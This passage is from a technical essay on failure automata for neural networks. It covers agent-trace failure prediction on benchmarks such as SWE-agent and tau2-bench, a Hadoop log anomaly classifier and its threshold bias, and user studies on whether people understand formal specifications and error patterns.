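To predict failures, they trained a separate classifier on labelled runs. It used the number of visits to each state, the length of messages, error rates and timing in each state, and how unusual the transitions were. They evaluated the classifier by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

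| Collection | Task | States | AUROC on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | using websites | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | safety test | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | using a desktop | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | programming | 25 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 19 | 0.779 |
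| OSWorld | using a desktop | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | programming (synthetic) | 10 | 0.703 |

These predictions are useful, but it is unclear how much the automaton contributes to them. On SWE-agent, simple statistics such as trace length and counts of each activity gave 0.720, compared with 0.799 for the full method. When both sets of features were used with the same simpler classifier, the difference shrank to 0.020 (0.813 against 0.793).

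Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that can stop a SWE-agent run early. On average, it flagged a run 32% of the way through, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed. But 84.3% of all SWE-agent runs fail, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise and would have caught every failure. Flagging every run also gives a slightly higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.914 against the monitor's 0.904). Cho and colleagues argue that the features still rank runs better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.66 a quarter of the way through.

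#### Why there is no certificate

In Bounded-L*, every accepting state has at least one word on which the network is known to fail. The trace automaton has nothing comparable, and it also accepts sequences that no agent has produced. Suppose many runs go user, search, edit, submit and many others go user, edit, search, submit. The automaton then accepts user, search, submit, because each transition in that sequence occurs in some run, even though no run skipped the edit. More data would not solve this problem, because recorded runs cannot show that a sequence is impossible.

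The paper proves that about 693 independent traces are enough to observe all 51 of SWE-agent's transitions with 95% confidence, if each occurs in at least 1% of traces. This guarantee covers the table of transitions, not failures. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they recover the observed pairs of activities and not the language that the agent generates.

For some tasks, no automaton over these symbols could separate the failed runs from the successful ones. On tau2-bench, Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the successful runs and another from the failed runs, and the two had the same structure. The two sets of runs differed only in how often the agent took each transition.

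Another, more basic obstacle is that a trace records what the agent did, and nobody can make the agent produce a chosen trace to see whether it fails. In a failure set, by contrast, a word is an input, so anyone can choose a word and run the network on it. A certificate for an agent would need symbols that the tester controls, such as the user's messages and the tools' replies. A membership query would then give the agent a chosen sequence of these and check whether it takes a forbidden action. This is feasible if a program can recognise the forbidden action, for example a refund without a login, but every query requires a full run of the agent.

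## What the automaton leaves unexplained

A failure automaton describes approximately which inputs a network gets wrong, and a person can often see from its states and loops what those inputs have in common. It does not explain why the network gets them wrong. In the running example, the training data may have contained no forbidden words that end in a, or somebody may have labelled such words as allowed. Either mistake could produce the same failures, and the learner would then return the same four states, because it uses only the network's outputs.

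The cause of the failures matters to anyone who wants to repair the network. In the web-shop study, Mayr and colleagues knew the cause in advance because they had planted the faults themselves. Their study of Hadoop logs is more realistic, since the automaton showed a pattern that nobody had planted.

### Abnormal logs that pass as normal

Hadoop's file system records its activity in logs. Each message belongs to one of 29 types, numbered from 0 to 28, so a log is a word over 29 symbols. Mayr and colleagues trained a network only on normal logs, cutting 4,856 of them into 56,283 overlapping pieces of ten messages each. The network reads a log one message at a time and estimates at each position how likely each type is to come next.

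The classifier uses these estimates to calculate a probability for the whole log, and it labels the log normal if this probability exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷. Mayr and colleagues tested it on 33,600 logs, half of them normal and half abnormal. It misclassified 2.65% of them, or roughly 890 logs. All of these were normal logs labeled abnormal, and they made up about 5.3% of the normal logs. Judging by this test alone, the classifier is a little too strict.

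Thirteen of the 29 message types never occur in the normal training logs. The first requirement was that the classifier flag every log containing one of these unfamiliar types. Every run of Bounded-L* returned a nonempty automaton, so the classifier certainly breaks this requirement. Mayr and colleagues conclude from the published seven-state automaton that the classifier can classify a log as normal even when one of its first two messages is of an unfamiliar type. They point to three two-arrow paths in the diagram that show this.

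At one point the paper attributes these violations to the second requirement, which limits messages of types 4 and 21 to five in total. This must be a mistake, because the paper reports the time of a first failure only for the first requirement and concludes that the second one holds. As described earlier, the wording of the second requirement is also the converse of the formula the learner checked.

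All the runs for the second requirement returned an empty automaton, but this may mean very little. A log can break the requirement only if at least six of its messages are of types 4 and 21. If D draws logs of ten uniformly random messages, only about 18 in a million do so. In that case, there is an 86% chance that even the larger test, with 8,295 logs, contained no forbidden log.

### Position or length?

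The study does not establish why the classifier passes logs with an unfamiliar message near the beginning. At least two explanations fit this pattern, both inferred from how the classifier works.

First, the position of the message matters. At the beginning of a log, the network has little to base its prediction on. The training pieces also started at arbitrary points in the logs, so the network had to learn to assign probability to many different types at the start. It may therefore give unfamiliar types a higher probability there than later, when it has more of the log as input.

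The second is that the fixed threshold favours short logs, wherever the unfamiliar message is. The figures below assume that the classifier calculates a log's probability in the natural way, by multiplying the estimates for its messages. Each additional message then lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose that the network gives each ordinary message a probability of 0.3 and an unfamiliar one 0.001. A log with one of each has a probability of 0.0003 and easily passes. A log with nine ordinary messages and an unfamiliar one has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the classifier flags it.

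This bias does not depend on the numbers in the example. The network has one output for each of the 29 types and none for the end of the log, so its estimates add up to 1 over all logs of each length. At most 5 million logs of each length can therefore have estimates above 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the limit mentioned earlier does not apply to all lengths combined, and the total can be infinite. The last column shows the geometric mean probability that the messages need for the log to pass.

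| Messages in the log | Possible logs | Largest share that can pass | Average probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 841 | all | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 707,281 | all | 0.02 |
| 5 | 20.5 million | 24% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 84 million | 0.21 |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 1 in 3.5 × 10²² | 0.46 |

Even a network that had learned nothing and gave every type the same probability would pass all logs of up to four messages and flag all longer ones.

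Readers can't easily use the diagram to distinguish the two explanations, because a two-message log is too short to contain a late message. In addition, if the classifier passes a log, it also passes every beginning of that log, since the shorter log is at least as probable. So a failure cut off right after its first unfamiliar message is still a failure. The shortest failures, which readers naturally look at first, therefore always end with the unfamiliar message.

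Length may also explain why the 33,600 test logs revealed no failures. A log with n messages, where n is at least ten, yields n − 9 training pieces. If all the training logs were that long, they had about 21 messages on average. If the test logs are similar, hardly any would be short enough to pass because of length alone. Whether the failures matter in practice would then depend on how people use the classifier. If it runs only on complete logs, it may never receive one with two messages, but if it monitors logs while Hadoop is still writing them, every log will be short at first.

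### A test that separates the causes

To find out which explanation is right, one can take a normal log of about 20 messages that the classifier passes and replace the second message with one of an unfamiliar type. If the automaton's description applies to the first two messages of the altered log, the classifier should pass them when they are tested without the rest. One can then vary the length of the log and the position of the unfamiliar message separately.

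| Change | If only the position matters | If only the threshold matters |
|---|---|---|
| Add back the remaining ordinary messages one by one | The altered log passes whenever the original does | The classifier flags the altered log at some length where the original still passes |
| In a five-message log, move the unfamiliar message from second to last place | The classifier starts to flag the log | The log still passes |

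The first change is especially clean because the network's estimates for earlier messages cannot depend on later ones, so the unfamiliar message keeps its position and probability as the log grows. However, an unfamiliar message may lower the network's estimates for the messages that follow. Recording the estimate for each message, and not just the final verdict, would reveal this and show directly whether unfamiliar types get higher probabilities at the beginning. The test should use many logs and all 13 unfamiliar types, since both explanations may be partly right.

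Some of the evidence may already exist. The classifier flagged all 16,800 abnormal test logs, so if any long ones begin with an unfamiliar message, the message's early position is not enough for a log to pass. The learner also always queries the one-message logs. If the classifier flags a log of one unfamiliar message, it must also flag every longer log that begins with that message.

One can also keep the network and change the threshold rule, for instance by flagging a log if any single message has a very low probability. If the short failures disappear and the number of false alarms hardly rises, the old rule was at least part of the cause. The average probability per message would be a worse choice because it creates the opposite bias. With the numbers from the example above and a cut-off of 0.2 for the average, the classifier would flag the log of ten messages but pass a log with 99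 ordinary messages and one unfamiliar message.

### Retraining as a test

Changing the training data and retraining can test whether the data caused the failures. Mayr and colleagues mention retraining only as a possible way to correct a fault. Yaacov and colleagues suggest using the automaton to check that a repair addresses the root cause, since the sequences that the automaton accepts should no longer fail after a proper fix. This is a useful regression test, but it can't identify the root cause. A filter that rejects every sequence the automaton accepts would also pass, without any change to the network.

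A proposed cause can be tested if it predicts how the network will classify words outside the new training data. In the running example, suppose an engineer suspects that the original data contained no forbidden words ending in a. She labels a few short witnesses correctly, such as bba, abba and bbaa, and continues training with them. She then tests forbidden words of length 20 that end in a. If the network now rejects most of these, the result supports her explanation. If it rejects only the witnesses she added, it may have memorised them.

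Further training can change a network's failures whatever data it uses, so she needs a comparison. She should train a second copy of the network for the same number of steps on words that the network already classified correctly. She should also test both copies on allowed words ending in *a*, since the network could remove all the failures by rejecting every word with that ending. Learning a new failure automaton afterwards and comparing it with the old one would reveal words whose classification has changed.

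Even a successful repair leaves some doubt about the original cause. Training on correctly labelled witnesses could remove the failures whether the original data lacked such words or contained a few with wrong labels. To tell which, the engineer would have to find and remove any wrong labels, then train a new network from scratch. In the web shop, this would mean training without the planted sequences.

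Simply adding its witnesses to the training data would not repair the Hadoop network. The network trains on normal logs and learns to assign them high probability, so training on abnormal logs in the same way would lead it to accept them. Retraining would require a different method that lowers the probability of the abnormal logs. If the threshold is the cause, retraining is probably the wrong repair.

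### Are the states inside the network?

We can prove a small part of any correspondence between the automaton's states and a recurrent network's memory from the network's answers. After reading a word, the network carries forward only its vector, so two words with the same vector must lead to the same answer after any continuation. In the running example, the network accepts ab but rejects bbab. Adding b to a and to bba therefore gives different answers, so the vectors after a and bba must be different.

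When the network wrongly accepts bba, its vector still contains enough information to reject the word if another b follows. The error is therefore not caused by losing the information about the two b's. This conclusion relies only on the network's outputs for a few words.

Two words that lead to the same state of the automaton can still have vectors that are far apart, because the automaton only represents differences that affect some later result. The states of a failure automaton also track the requirement, which the network may not represent at all.

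Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, studied how hidden state vectors correspond to automaton states in 1,350 recurrent networks, each trained on a regular language whose smallest automaton was known. They gave each network and its automaton the same words and recorded the vector and the state after every symbol. In one analysis, they tried to predict the state from the vector with linear classifiers. In another, they used four clustering algorithms to group similar vectors without using the states, and measured how often a group contained vectors from different states.

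They report that the vectors of well-trained networks were separable by state, and that the clusters matched the states in most of the cases they examined. But the match does not have to be one to one. They also built networks by hand that carry out a given automaton exactly, and these have a cluster for every transition. A network built this way for the running example, which has four states and two symbols, would have eight clusters.

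Muškardin and colleagues summarise some earlier results that are less encouraging. Zeng and Smyth found that the clusters became unstable on longer sequences. Michalenko and colleagues could decode automaton states from the vectors with linear functions, but for some networks they had to merge several states into one. Kolen had warned much earlier that dividing the vectors into a finite number of groups loses information.

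These studies compare a network with the automaton for the language it was trained to recognise. A failure automaton describes where the network departs from its task, so their results may not apply to it. One could repeat the analysis with failure states, fitting the linear classifier on short words and testing it on longer ones. Good predictions would show that the vector contains information about the failure state, but the network might not use it. Testing whether it does would require changing the vector slightly in the direction the classifier relies on and checking whether the network's later answers change as predicted. We would learn nothing new by replacing the whole vector with one from another word, because the network would then continue exactly as if it had read that word.

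A search for the automaton's states in the network's vectors could fail even if the automaton is right. The Hadoop classifier, for example, multiplies the network's estimates outside the network. If the threshold is the cause, the automaton's states mostly track how small this product has become, and the product is not part of the network's vector.

### Do people understand the automata?

The papers on failure automata do not test whether people understand the diagrams. Mayr and colleagues call theirs interpretable and support this with worked examples that they explain themselves. Yaacov and colleagues write that smaller automata are generally easier to understand, and they judge their method by the number of states. They leave studying whether practitioners benefit to future work. They also suggest that a tool could make a diagram easier to read by minimising the number of arrows between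 different states. This is plausible, but the number of arrows, like the number of states, is an easily counted substitute for measuring understanding.

Related fields have tested readers on similar tasks, and the results are not reassuring.

#### Judging formal specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable. None had tested this claim on people other than the authors.

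They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. The participants saw the starting position of a simple game in which the blue team has to capture a flag, along with a specification of the blue team's plans. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical values and time limits to operators like those of LTL. Each participant judged 30 specifications, choosing one of three answers for each: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and loses.

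On average, the participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50% on average. The participants tended to accept specifications whether valid or not, and were usually wrong when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

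Participants familiar with formal methods did better, but they were also very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did.

Perhaps the most relevant result for failure automata is that the complexity of a specification did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. This is weak evidence against using size as a stand-in for understanding, because all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on the complex ones. An automaton with four states could still be much easier to understand than one with 37.

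The tendency to accept a specification after finding one good example probably carries over more directly. Someone checking a description such as "the network accepts forbidden words that end in a" may follow one path that fits and miss another that doesn't. The arrow-by-arrow check described earlier guards against this only if the reader completes it.

#### Reading and writing temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied people who had already learned LTL. A first round with 90 students produced the questions. Three more rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence satisfied a formula.

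| Group | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Judging single sequences was easier. Greenman and colleagues counted misconceptions in 82 of 728 answers, or about 11%. Nearly half of these 82 came from the belief that "x until y" allows x to continue forever without y, when LTL requires y to happen eventually.

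Readers of an automaton should make fewer mistakes of this kind, because they can follow the arrows for a given word without remembering what an operator means. Describing the whole automaton in English is more like translating a formula, and one of the observed mistakes seems likely to recur. One formula required that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. Several students translated this as "red blinks forever", but a light that is never on also satisfies the formula. Their translation is correct only if the light comes on in the first two steps. Similarly, a reader may describe what happens inside a loop and forget to say which words enter it.

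Greenman and colleagues think students might have avoided this mistake if the question had also asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that does not. Similarly, a reader of a failure automaton could write one word that fits each description and one that does not, then run both on the network.

A wrongly written requirement produces false failures, and even researchers who knew LTL got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. The participants had no tools to check what their formulas meant, so an engineer who tests a requirement on examples may do better.

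#### Guessing a pattern from errors

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to reading a failure automaton, but with images. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, grouped images on which a network often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images, some chosen by the algorithms and some made up of random errors. For each group, they described a kind of image on which they thought the network did badly.

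This produced 180 descriptions. Johnson and colleagues then looked for new images that fitted each description and found enough for 136. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on images of that object in general. Only 51% were correct (73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors). Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

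A description's fit to the images in a group was almost no guide to whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the errors from a broader category of images on which the network may do well overall. For instance, a group might contain mostly failures on snowy pictures even though the network is usually right about such pictures. Three people described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups the algorithms had chosen.

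The pattern "contains bba" was misleading in the same way in the running example, and a reader is more likely to avoid that mistake with an automaton than with a set of errors. If the reader writes the description as a regular expression or a small automaton, a computer can search for words that the description and the learned automaton classify differently, just as it can for two learned automata. For images, Johnson and colleagues similarly recommend showing people examples that contradict their guess.

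#### A test with failure automata

An experiment could directly test whether a smaller automaton helps. Some participants would get the exact automaton, others a smaller separating automaton, and the rest a list of failures and correctly rejected words. All would predict the network's answers on new words and state their confidence. Half of the forbidden words should be failures, so that always answering "failure" gives no advantage, and some should be near misses such as bbab.

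The test should also include allowed words, because readers of the separating automaton have to remember to check the requirement first. If they often forget, the diagram with fewer states could be the harder one to use.
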